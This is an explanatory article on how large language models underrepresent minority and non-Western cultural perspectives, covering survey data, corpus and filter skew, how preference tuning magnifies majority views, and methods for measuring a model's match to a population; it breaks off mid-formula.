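# Underrepresented perspectives in large language models and the case for testing sociocultural alignment before global deployment

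## What does it mean for a language model to represent a perspective?

A large language model is a computer system that learns to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and the same model usually serves users in many countries. People ask for help with homework and code, but also with questions that have no agreed answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026) writes in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* that hundreds of millions of people consult these systems about careers, family conflicts, health and relationships. Researchers have therefore asked whose perspective the answers represent. A perspective here means the opinions, values, practices and knowledge common in a group of people.

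Countries differ on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. The World Values Survey, a research programme that has run national surveys of beliefs since 1981, asks people this question, and King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares the answers in 24 countries. In Japan 26% agree that there is such a duty, in Sweden 30%, in the United States 40%, in South Korea 58%, in Nigeria 94%, and in Egypt and China 98%. Western countries also differ widely from one another, with France (73%) and Italy (75%) far closer to Russia than to Britain (31%).

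Suppose a user writes that her mother can no longer live alone and asks whether she has to look after her. Answering "yes" agrees with nearly everyone in Egypt and contradicts most Swedes. Answering "that is your own choice" treats as optional something that 98% of Chinese respondents call a duty, even though it sounds neutral. A list of considerations is more neutral, but the model must still choose which to include and which to put first. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) concede in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that even this kind of answer may never be completely neutral, only fairer.

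In practice the default tends to be individualist. Jeripity Venkata put ten family and work dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, the models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan it reversed, and the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese respondents are, which fits the 26% above. These figures are rough, because two other language models did the scoring and agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). The study also compares each dilemma with a single survey item, and the match is sometimes loose. For example, it pairs the dilemma of an eldest child thinking of life abroad with a question about obedience.

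### Where a default answer comes from

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, software splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and reproducing the frequencies in the text keeps the penalty low over the whole corpus. If seven in ten passages about frail parents end with a child taking them in, a well-trained model will give such endings a probability of about 70%. Sorensen and colleagues infer that more text from a population ought to improve its representation. But a corpus doesn't represent everyone equally, because people who write a great deal online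 count for more in it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes pretrained models as matching, to a degree, the opinions in their training data.

A pretrained model continues text and is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically start by training it on demonstrations, which are sample conversations with good replies. Next comes preference tuning, in which raters compare two answers to the same prompt and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons are used to train a separate reward model that scores answers, and the assistant then learns to produce high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues object that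 preference-based methods assume an "average" human preference and treat variation among people as noise. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the reply that stresses the daughter's freedom, training pushes the model towards that reply for every user, including those who would side with the other 40.

### Values, practices and knowledge

Most researchers in this area speak of "culture", but hardly any define it. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 90 papers, none of which explicitly defines the term. Each study instead uses a countable proxy, such as food, kinship terms or answers to a values survey. The choice of proxy matters because a model can be wrong about a group in quite different ways.

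A language model can misjudge people's values and opinions, meaning what they believe is right. It would make this mistake by telling a Nigerian user, as if it were common sense, that nobody owes their parents care.

Practices and norms are what people do and expect of each other, such as who lives with whom, which sibling takes the parents in, and how to raise the subject with a father. *SpecEval* (2025), a method for testing whether models follow written rules of behaviour, includes the question "Why do some adults still live with their parents?" Its sample bad answer calls these adults immature and describes living independently as the modern, correct way. Its sample good answer explains that many families find practical benefits and closeness in a shared home. The bad answer treats one region's household as normal and judges the others against it.

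A model may also have factual knowledge about a society, such as whether the law obliges children to support their parents, what a state pension pays, or what a festival is for. The share of people who hold an opinion is also a fact, so a model may correctly report that 94% of Nigerians accept the duty of care and, later in the same conversation, give a Nigerian advice that doesn't take that duty into account.

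Adilazuarda and colleagues find that much of the research has focused on values and has largely neglected what linguists call aboutness, the topics that people in a culture consider worth raising. A reply about the frail mother could contain no false statements and still never mention the user's brothers, even though their share of the burden is the main question in her family.

### Three meanings of representing a view

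Even when the group and the subject are settled, "represent" is still ambiguous. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things a developer might want from a model when people disagree.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. (The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time.) On the care question, a model that took this approach would set out the case for a binding duty, the case for public or paid care, and the positions in between. But somebody has to decide what is reasonable, and a model that gives a fringe view equal space creates false balance.

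*Steerable pluralism* means faithfully adopting a stated view on request. A user might ask for the answer that a devout grandmother in rural Poland would give. Changing the answer is not enough, because a model can respond to a demographic label with a stereotype instead of the preferences found among the group's members, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Broad labels make this worse because they hide differences among the people they cover.

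*Distributional pluralism* means matching a population's spread of answers. For a question x and a group G, the model should give each answer y about as often as the group does:

P_model(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x)

In the World Values Survey (2024) file for Mongolia, for example, 18.7% of respondents agree strongly that children have the duty of care, 41.2% agree, 21% neither agree nor disagree, 14.8% disagree and 4.3% disagree strongly, before weighting. A model that matched Mongolia would endorse the duty in about 600 of 1,000 separate conversations and reject it in about 190. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for China, 62% agree strongly and 36.2% agree, so a model that nearly always endorsed the duty would be accurate there. Matching a population has two drawbacks. The model would express harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and it would need a target population, which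 a general-purpose assistant does not obviously have.

A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. Suppose three models are tested in Mongolia. The first answers every question about the duty of care with the same fair survey of opinion, even when asked to speak only for the strict view, and it always picks "agree" when it has to choose one option. The second picks options in the same proportions as Mongolians do, but it gives each user a single verdict without mentioning that their neighbours differ, and it doesn't argue for the minority view when instructed to. The third can speak convincingly for anyone on request, but without such a request it tells every user that the choice is theirs.

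Current assistants resemble the first of these more than the second, and post-training seems to be the reason. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment mostly packs the diversity of answers into longer replies rather than reducing it, so that each reply covers what several separate samples from the pretrained model would have said. Taylor Sorensen is more critical in the thesis *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, finding that instruction tuning makes models harder to steer and worse at matching populations. On questions with many valid answers, it also leads to mode collapse, where a model keeps returning the same few. The two findings are compatible because a model can cover four opinions in one long reply but give that same reply to everyone, which removes the variation between answers.

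Research has covered the three meanings unevenly. Among 29 papers that met their criteria for a clear aim and a real human reference group, Wu and Bodhwani found work on steering and on spreads for both countries and subgroups. The four papers on presenting a range of views all treated a population as a whole, and none broke down its results by country or subgroup to check whether a model covers each one's views equally well.

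### Underrepresented perspectives and sociocultural alignment

A perspective is underrepresented when it appears in a model's answers much less, or much less accurately, than we would expect from the share of people who hold it in the population the model serves. Sociocultural alignment is a broader measure of how well a model's answers fit the values, norms and knowledge of a specified population, including its minorities. This definition leaves open whether a model's answers should fit that population.

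Discussions of the imbalance often use the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), which describes the populations that psychologists have studied most. Sorensen and colleagues apply the term to language models, and summarise many of them as skewing "male, White, American, liberal, and wealthy". Only one of those five words refers to a country, and a poor, conservative or Black American can be as badly served as someone in Lagos. "Underrepresented" therefore has to cover minorities within a country as well as whole regions.

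National averages hide such people. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the national average of 50% right, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Few existing tests would detect this error. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, examined 105 benchmarks for cultural alignment and found that 97.1% of the datasets look only at the majority's position. Region and language are the most common ways of defining a group. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that caste gets little attention because the list of groups follows Western debates about diversity. Language is also a crude guide, since a question typed in Mandarin could come from Taiwan or China. In the World Values Survey (2024)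 file for Taiwan, 21.3% agree strongly with the duty of care, about a third of the share in China.

### The surveys that serve as yardsticks

To say that a model misses a population, researchers need to know what the population thinks. Many rely on two programmes.

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022. Its sister project, the European Values Study, combines data from both programmes into a set of more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions. National teams draw random samples of adults living in private households, regardless of citizenship. The target is an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million inhabitants, and 1,500 or more in large and diverse ones. Most interviews are face to face.

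Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveys more often and asks more about politics and current affairs. Its 2026 round interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May, according to ThePrint's *Trump's global ratings fall* (2026). For door-to-door surveys, Pew selects districts at random, then smaller areas down to a city block or village, then homes at a fixed interval along a route, and finally one adult in each home, according to its *Survey Mode and Sample Design*. Pew does not use opt-in online panels to measure opinion abroad, because it doubts that they are representative.

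The World Values Survey and Pew Research Center's surveys both leave out some populations. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey includes only Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe from sub-Saharan Africa. The notes on political ideology in Pew's *Methodology* (2026) name the surveyed places, and China and Russia are not among them. Some samples also miss parts of a country. The South Korean sample left out Jeju Island, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*, and a sampling document for Myanmar in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) records fieldwork in only 11 states and divisions. National teams must translate the World Values Survey questionnaire into any language that at least 15% of the population speaks, but translation into less widely spoken languages is optional. In the United States, the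 World Values Survey ran only in English in 2017, whereas Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish.

The data also become outdated. China's answers on parental care are from 2018, and the eighth wave will not finish until the end of 2028, according to Alexander (2022) in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. That project's South African sample involves 4,000 face-to-face interviews in seven languages, roughly triple the usual number, which shows how much work it takes to survey a diverse country.

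Sample size limits what a survey can show about minorities. Pew Research Center (2025) cautions that the margin of error is larger for subsamples. By the standard formula for a simple random sample, a survey of 1,200 people has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. A minority that makes up 5% of the country would account for about 60 of those people, and the margin for that group would be about 13 points.

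## Why do models lean towards dominant viewpoints?

Models come to favor dominant viewpoints through several stages of training. The pretraining text comes mostly from some populations, and filters discard part of what others wrote. A fairly small number of people and companies then decide what counts as a good answer, and the mathematics of preference tuning can make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time.

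### Whose text goes into the corpus

Many pretraining corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages. Common Crawl lists Google's C4, the RefinedWeb corpus behind the Falcon models, and Hugging Face's FineWeb among the datasets derived from its archive. The web is heavily English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports that on 15 August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German, and that the English share had barely changed in a year. Yet only about one person in five speaks English, even counting second-language speakers, and Spanish has roughly four times as many speakers as German. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) adds that languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have too little text online, even when they have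 hundreds of millions of speakers.

Training corpora are more skewed towards English than the web is. FineWeb holds over 15 trillion tokens of English, while FineWeb-2 holds over 3 trillion words across 1,868 combinations of language and script, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Tokens and words are different units, but even at two tokens a word, there would be more than twice as much text in English as in all the FineWeb-2 languages combined. The English share was even higher for some commercial models, at about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2, according to Nayeem and Rafiei's *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and the training data of later models may differ.

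Some of the excess English comes from how the pages are collected. Common Crawl reported in one of its crawl notes that its crawler was again sending websites a header requesting English content. A site with both English and Indonesian versions would then tend to supply the English one. In December 2024 the organisation began a Web Languages Project to address the overrepresentation of English, and invited speakers of other languages to take part.

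The English text also leans towards the United States. Nayeem and Rafiei counted occurrences of 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms in six pretraining corpora. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the occurrences, and American vocabulary 61% to 75%. British conventions are a useful comparison because schools, courts and newspapers in many former colonies adopted them. Spelling does not directly measure values, and a writer in Lagos may well type "color". But the count suggests that much of the English in these corpora was written by Americans or for them.

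Nobody can say precisely where the rest comes from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to use web addresses to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, but found a usable signal for only 25.6%. Even among the labels in their highest confidence tier, only 41% matched the region the page declared, and 22% matched the server's location. Text that a Kenyan writes on a .com platform will usually be among the three quarters of documents without a usable signal. Any figure for the share of Kenyan text in a corpus is therefore a rough estimate.

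The people who write in a language aren't a representative sample of its speakers. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, argue that when a corpus has little text in a language, that text mostly records the prestigious varieties and leaves out how people speak in other settings. They also describe a disadvantage that arises before training, when developers build the vocabulary of tokens from word frequencies. Common words get their own tokens, while rare words are split into fragments. Words that matter in a less documented culture are split more often, and the model has fewer examples from which to learn what the fragments mean together.

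### What quality filters remove

Before training, developers filter the raw web crawl to remove spam, advertising and machine-generated lists. The filters need some definition of good text, so developers often train a small classifier to tell a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to, from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that resemble the reference. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, such classifiers tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

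Another kind of filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text low probability. A page in a minority dialect scores badly if the filter's model was trained on little text in that dialect. Language identification software also often mislabels less common languages and dialects, and the mislabeled pages then fail the next check. *Reflections and New Directions* concludes that the pipeline as a whole effectively removes minority dialects and low-resource languages. Some developers now use an existing language model to grade pages for quality, which probably passes that model's preferences on to the model trained on those pages.

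The effect also reaches groups within the United States, the best-documented country. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that open pretraining corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language, the varieties of English that many Black Americans speak. C4, for example, drops every page that contains a word on a block list of offensive terms, regardless of who is using the word or why, and this disproportionately removes African American Language.

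### From broad text to narrow tasks

Post-training data differ from the web in subject as well as origin. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets according to whether they contained anything culturally specific, such as a festival, a social norm or a contested political question. Such content appeared in 65% of the pretraining sample, compared with 12% of a popular set of demonstrations, 18% of a preference dataset, and 0.8% of a dataset for training models to reason. The share falls mainly because mathematics, code and science dominate the later stages of training.

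These percentages are less reliable than they appear. The pretraining sample contained 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so it was far more multilingual than a typical corpus. The labels for post-training data cover only the prompts. Human annotators also agreed poorly on what counts as cultural, with scores between 0.24 and 0.57 depending on the language, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But these problems can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 65% and 1%. Nor is a scarcity of cultural content inevitable. In the Aya dataset, which a multilingual community wrote by hand, 68% of prompts had cultural content, although Aya is much smaller than the datasets developers usually rely on. Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places represented but did not raise the overall share of cultural content.

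Sahu and colleagues suspect that heavy training on technical tasks makes models lose some of their cultural knowledge. Counting samples can't establish this, but it does show that models get few chances in post-training to learn that a good answer in one society may be a bad one in another.

### Who rates the answers and who writes the rules

The public rarely learns whose judgements go into preference tuning. In 2022, OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) note in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that most human preference datasets since then have not described their raters. Often no human rates the answers at all. Three of the four chat assistants in the study had learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4, so the preferences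 built into one company's model passed to models made by others.

The preference data also favour American English. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms outnumbered British ones in all 21 public post-training datasets they checked. The American share was 76% overall and 81% in the data for preferences, reward models and safety.

Developers also make choices that raters never see, such as which prompts to include, who writes the demonstrations, and what the assistant should do when a question is contested. These choices can spread unintentionally to other models trained on the assistant's answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers or decline to take sides. In the relevant part of WildChat, 72% of the samples were neutral, and the models trained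 on it became more neutral too. When the researchers instead used Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers in which 67% of the relevant samples supported whatever the question was about, one of the models became more supportive of immigration. The people who assembled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up values from them.

Plum and colleagues cite a comparison of Chinese and American models in which each reflected some of its own society's values. The comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the training text, because Chinese developers also train on more Chinese text.

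### How preference tuning magnifies a majority

Suppose that a prompt has two possible replies, y and y′, and that a majority of raters, a share p, prefers y. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that the tuned model will produce y in a share of conversations far larger than p.

Let r be the score that the reward model in RLHF gives a reply. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring y depends only on the difference between the two scores:

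p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Solving for the difference gives r(y) − r(y′) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 80% of raters prefer y, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. Since only the difference matters, we can set r(y) = ln p and r(y′) = ln(1 − p).

Training then looks for the policy π, meaning the model's probabilities for the possible replies, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

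Here π_ref is the reference model, which is the assistant as it stood before preference tuning. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved away from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price, the best policy would always give the reply with the highest score, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. With it, the best policy weights each reply by its reference probability and by an exponential of its score:

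π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Putting in the two scores gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

π(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) · (1 − p)^(1/β)

so the odds of the majority's reply are the reference odds multiplied by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). The exponent does the damage. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

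When p = 0.8, the odds among raters are 4 to 1. If β = 0.1 and both replies are equally likely under the reference model, the odds in the tuned model are 4^10, or 1,048,576 to 1, so the majority's reply appears 99.9999% of the time. With β = 1, the exponent is 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and each reply appears in proportion to its support among raters. The other entries below use the same formula.

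| Raters who prefer the reply | Model's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The second row is the case from the previous section, in which 60 of 100 raters prefer the reply that stresses the daughter's freedom. At β = 0.1, the model would express the view of the other 40 in fewer than two conversations in 100. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it magnifies the majority's preference just as much.

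The result depends on several assumptions. It pools all raters into a single p, as if they were one somewhat unsure person, and uses one reward for everyone. It assumes that training reaches the optimum, but developers often stop early. It also allows only two replies, although a real assistant can write a third that mentions both views and that most raters like best. The assumption of equal reference weights matters less when the majority is large. At p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, if the reference model favoured the minority's reply by 1,000 to 1, the trained model would still favour the majority's by about 1,000 to 1.

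Magnifying a majority is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues mention a disagreement rate of 37% in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. If four raters in five spot an error in a sum, nobody wants the model to repeat the error in a fifth of its answers. But the objective treats a careless click and a sincere conviction about filial duty the same way. It also magnifies the majority view among raters, so a view that most users hold can disappear if few raters hold it.

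### When the starting point is already skewed

Setting β to 1 would not be enough to restore minority views. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with a reward model that captures the raters' preferences perfectly, the tuned model does not match those preferences unless the reference model gives the replies equal probability. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds are the raters' odds times the reference odds. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reply that affirms a duty of care, but the reference model gives it a 10% chance, against 90% for "that is your own choice". The weights are 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the reply that most raters prefer appears in only 14% of conversations. At β = 0.1, it would appear in about 86%. A low β thus lets the raters' majority preference outweigh the corpus but suppresses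 the raters' minority view, while a high β preserves variety along with any lean in the corpus.

In the extreme case, the reference model gives a reply almost no probability, and no reward can make that reply likely. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They tested for it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating pairs of replies and comparing their probabilities. In many pairs, the reference models gave one reply nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. But a reply's probability is a product of one factor per token, so longer replies tend to have lower probabilities, and some of these lopsided pairs may differ more in length than in viewpoint.

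Pooling the raters does harm of its own. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, divide the raters into groups and compare a model tuned on everyone's preferences with the model that would be best for one group. They prove that the shortfall for the group is at least

C · ε · (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C collects constants of the training set-up. For equally distinctive groups, the guaranteed shortfall is nearly twice as large for one that supplies 10% of the raters as for one that supplies 50%. In a demonstration with film reviews, most of the simulated raters cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about brevity. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews and ignored brevity entirely.

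Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward can't be ideal for groups that disagree. They call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't rule out a compromise that serves all of them tolerably. The bound does imply that if a developer pools all raters' votes, recruiting a few raters from a small and distinctive population will change little.

### An experiment with controlled mixtures of opinion

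Theorems about optimal policies don't show what ordinary training does. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured this by controlling the opinions in the training data. They took questions from Pew's American surveys on which two groups gave different majority answers. The groups were divided by party for 200 questions, by education for 156 and by religion for 104. They then reworded some of these questions 25 times each and built eleven training sets, in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of 10 percentage points.

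The researchers trained each of three pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, on these sets in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on demonstrations. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest. The researchers then took each finished model's answers that matched either group's majority and calculated the share that matched the first group's. A score of 0.8 after training on a 70% mixture would mean that training had magnified the imbalance.

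On questions that the training data covered, every path magnified the imbalance in the data. On new questions the models also moved towards the dominant group, but less, and the effect levelled off once one side had more than about 70% of the examples. Scoring only the most likely answer could have caused part of the magnification, because a model that gives the Democratic answer a 70% probability on every question would be scored as choosing it every time. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, when they mixed in general training data, and when they started from models that were already assistants.

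The derivation does not cover two of these findings. First, SFT alone magnified the imbalance, although it has no KL penalty and should in principle reproduce the frequencies in its data. Second, the choice of training method affected the magnification more than the choice of model or group. SFT and the paths ending in DPO magnified the imbalance most, while those ending in GRPO magnified it least. This is probably because GRPO learns only from differences among the model's own answers, so it has little to learn from once most of them agree, while DPO keeps pushing the chosen answer above the rejected one regardless. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores changed almost linearly with the data mixture, so they still took on the leaning of the data but hardly exaggerated it.

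The researchers also tried to undo a political lean in Llama models, using the questions that divide Republicans from Democrats. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every model back to the middle. DPO on balanced data changed the models little, and a strongly partisan one needed a clear majority of opposing examples to shift. Some models that went through GRPO never returned to balance, whatever the mixture of examples. How to correct a model late in its development therefore depends on its training history, which outsiders usually can't see.

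Models can also pick up opinions from training data that contain none. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. Liu and colleagues had opinionated teachers answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The students picked up some of their teachers' leanings from those answers alone, in every combination of test, student, group and training path. Developers who buy or generate seemingly neutral training data from another model may therefore pass its political leanings on to their own.

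All the groups in this experiment are American, and they share a language and a national debate. The training sets are also cruder than anything a developer would use, because they consist largely of opinion questions, each answered with a group's majority view. The effect probably has the same direction for differences between countries, but the experiment gives no estimate of its size there.

### What alignment did to earlier models

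Ryan and colleagues made one of the first comparisons of models before and after each stage of post-training. They examined nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, all small and now several generations old, but their results on opinion fit the later work. Using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, they measured how much closer each model's answers were to American opinion than to opinion elsewhere. The pretrained Llama 2 was 0.3 percentage points closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion, and its chat version was 4.5 points closer. For China, the gap grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The pretrained model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American, but the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American. The gaps for Germany and Australia barely changed.

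Dialects showed a similar pattern. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player helps another guess a secret word, and had to name the word. Before post-training, they did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. SFT raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points on American transcripts, 20 on Nigerian ones and 15 on Indian ones. The gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.

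Training models to be assistants mostly improved their performance across languages. On a reading test in nine languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu, the assistants improved significantly in most and became significantly worse in none. On a harder test, where models had to extract an answer from a passage, the Tülu assistant improved in six of the nine. Its developers had meant to train it in English, but 13% of their demonstrations were in other languages, mostly because users had shared multilingual conversations with chatbots. In Bengali, however, all four assistants became worse at extracting answers, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. The researchers found only 71 Bengali examples in Tülu's data and none in the data for another model, Zephyr. Small amounts of data can evidently help a great deal, so leaving a language out is a choice that developers could reverse fairly cheaply.

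The study also gives a reason not to blame the reward model for everything. The reward model used to train an assistant called Starling ranked countries in nearly the same order as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But Starling did not adopt that ranking. Its own ranking stayed close to that of the pretrained model it came from, presumably because preference tuning included few questions about countries.

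### How much each stage contributes

Within post-training, the best evidence suggests that this lean comes from the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout training and had each copy answer 550 contested questions, with GPT-4o classifying every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT changed the models' answers quickly. One Llama model trained on WildChat became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training.

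Preference tuning on two popular datasets changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, though it reached 27 points for one method on climate change. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets mostly take the same side and differ in style and length, so comparing them gives a model little information about values. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. On these pairs, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers agreed with its existing tendency, but moved the model only partway when they did not. PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, barely changed the model's stance because the KL penalty kept it close to its starting point.

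The formula derived by Slocum and colleagues describes where preference tuning would end up if it ran to completion on comparisons that really divide people. Much actual tuning stops earlier and uses less divisive comparisons, so it probably contributes less to the current lean on contested questions than the formula suggests. Its contribution would grow if developers collected more comparisons about values, as many critics of current models want, but still pooled them into a single reward.

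It is harder to tell how much of the lean comes from pretraining. The pretrained models that Ryan and colleagues tested showed little preference for American opinion over that of other countries, which suggests that most of the preference developed later. But the models' rankings of countries came from pretraining and persisted through later training. Adding more text from a region is not enough to remove the lean either. Plum and colleagues summarise research in which even models designed for Arabic favoured Western names and settings when writing in Arabic. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study. To isolate its influence, researchers would have to train models from scratch on different corpora and give them identical post-training, which is far more expensive than the experiments described here.

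## How is the match between a model and a population measured?

Most researchers give a model a questionnaire designed for people and compare its answers with human answers. Two studies established this method. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models with groups in the United States, and *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Later studies have changed the questions, the way they read the model's answers, or the formula that compares those answers with human ones.

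### From a survey question to two distributions

Take a question with two options, A for "adult children have a duty to care for their parents" and B for "they have no such duty". The researcher shows the model the question and asks for a letter. The researcher then reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. If "A" has a probability of 0.57 and "B" has 0.03, then

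P_model(A) = 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.03) = 0.95

and the model's opinion distribution is 95% A and 5% B. Many surveys also let people decline to answer. Santurkar and colleagues compare refusals separately, because a refusal has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". The models they tested seldom refused, in some cases only 1–2% of the time, although developers encourage assistants not to take sides on contentious issues.

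A raw count of people's survey answers would carry over any imbalance in the sample. Suppose half of a country's adults live in rural areas but only 40% of the respondents do. Each rural answer then gets a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and each urban answer 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. An option's share is the total weight of the people who chose it, divided by the total weight of everyone who answered. Santurkar and colleagues use the weights that Pew supplies. Durmus and colleagues give a formula that divides the number of people who chose an option by the number who answered, so groups underrepresented in the sample also count for too little in the results the model is compared with.

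Not every developer lets outsiders see token probabilities. For *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), the researchers could get the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but for GPT-5 they had to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Counting can miss rare answers. If a model expresses a view once in 100 conversations on average, 100 repetitions will miss it about 37% of the time.

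Another option is to ask the model to state the percentages itself, or to write, say, 30 sample answers at once, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes. Stated percentages usually fit human surveys better. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), token probabilities matched human groups less well than an even split across all the options did, because models put so much probability on one or two answers.

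The percentages a model states for a group reflect the information it has learned about that group, and may differ from the answers it would give a user. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three open models to predict the opinions of specific groups on questions from the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability. Stated percentages are a reasonable choice for simulating an opinion poll, but researchers need token probabilities or repeated answers to find out what users will be told.

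### Comparing the two distributions

The simplest test asks whether the model's most likely answer is also the population's most common one. To take account of the other answers as well, many researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Let P be the model's distribution, Q the population's, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

D(P ‖ M) = Σ P(i) · log₂(P(i) / M(i))

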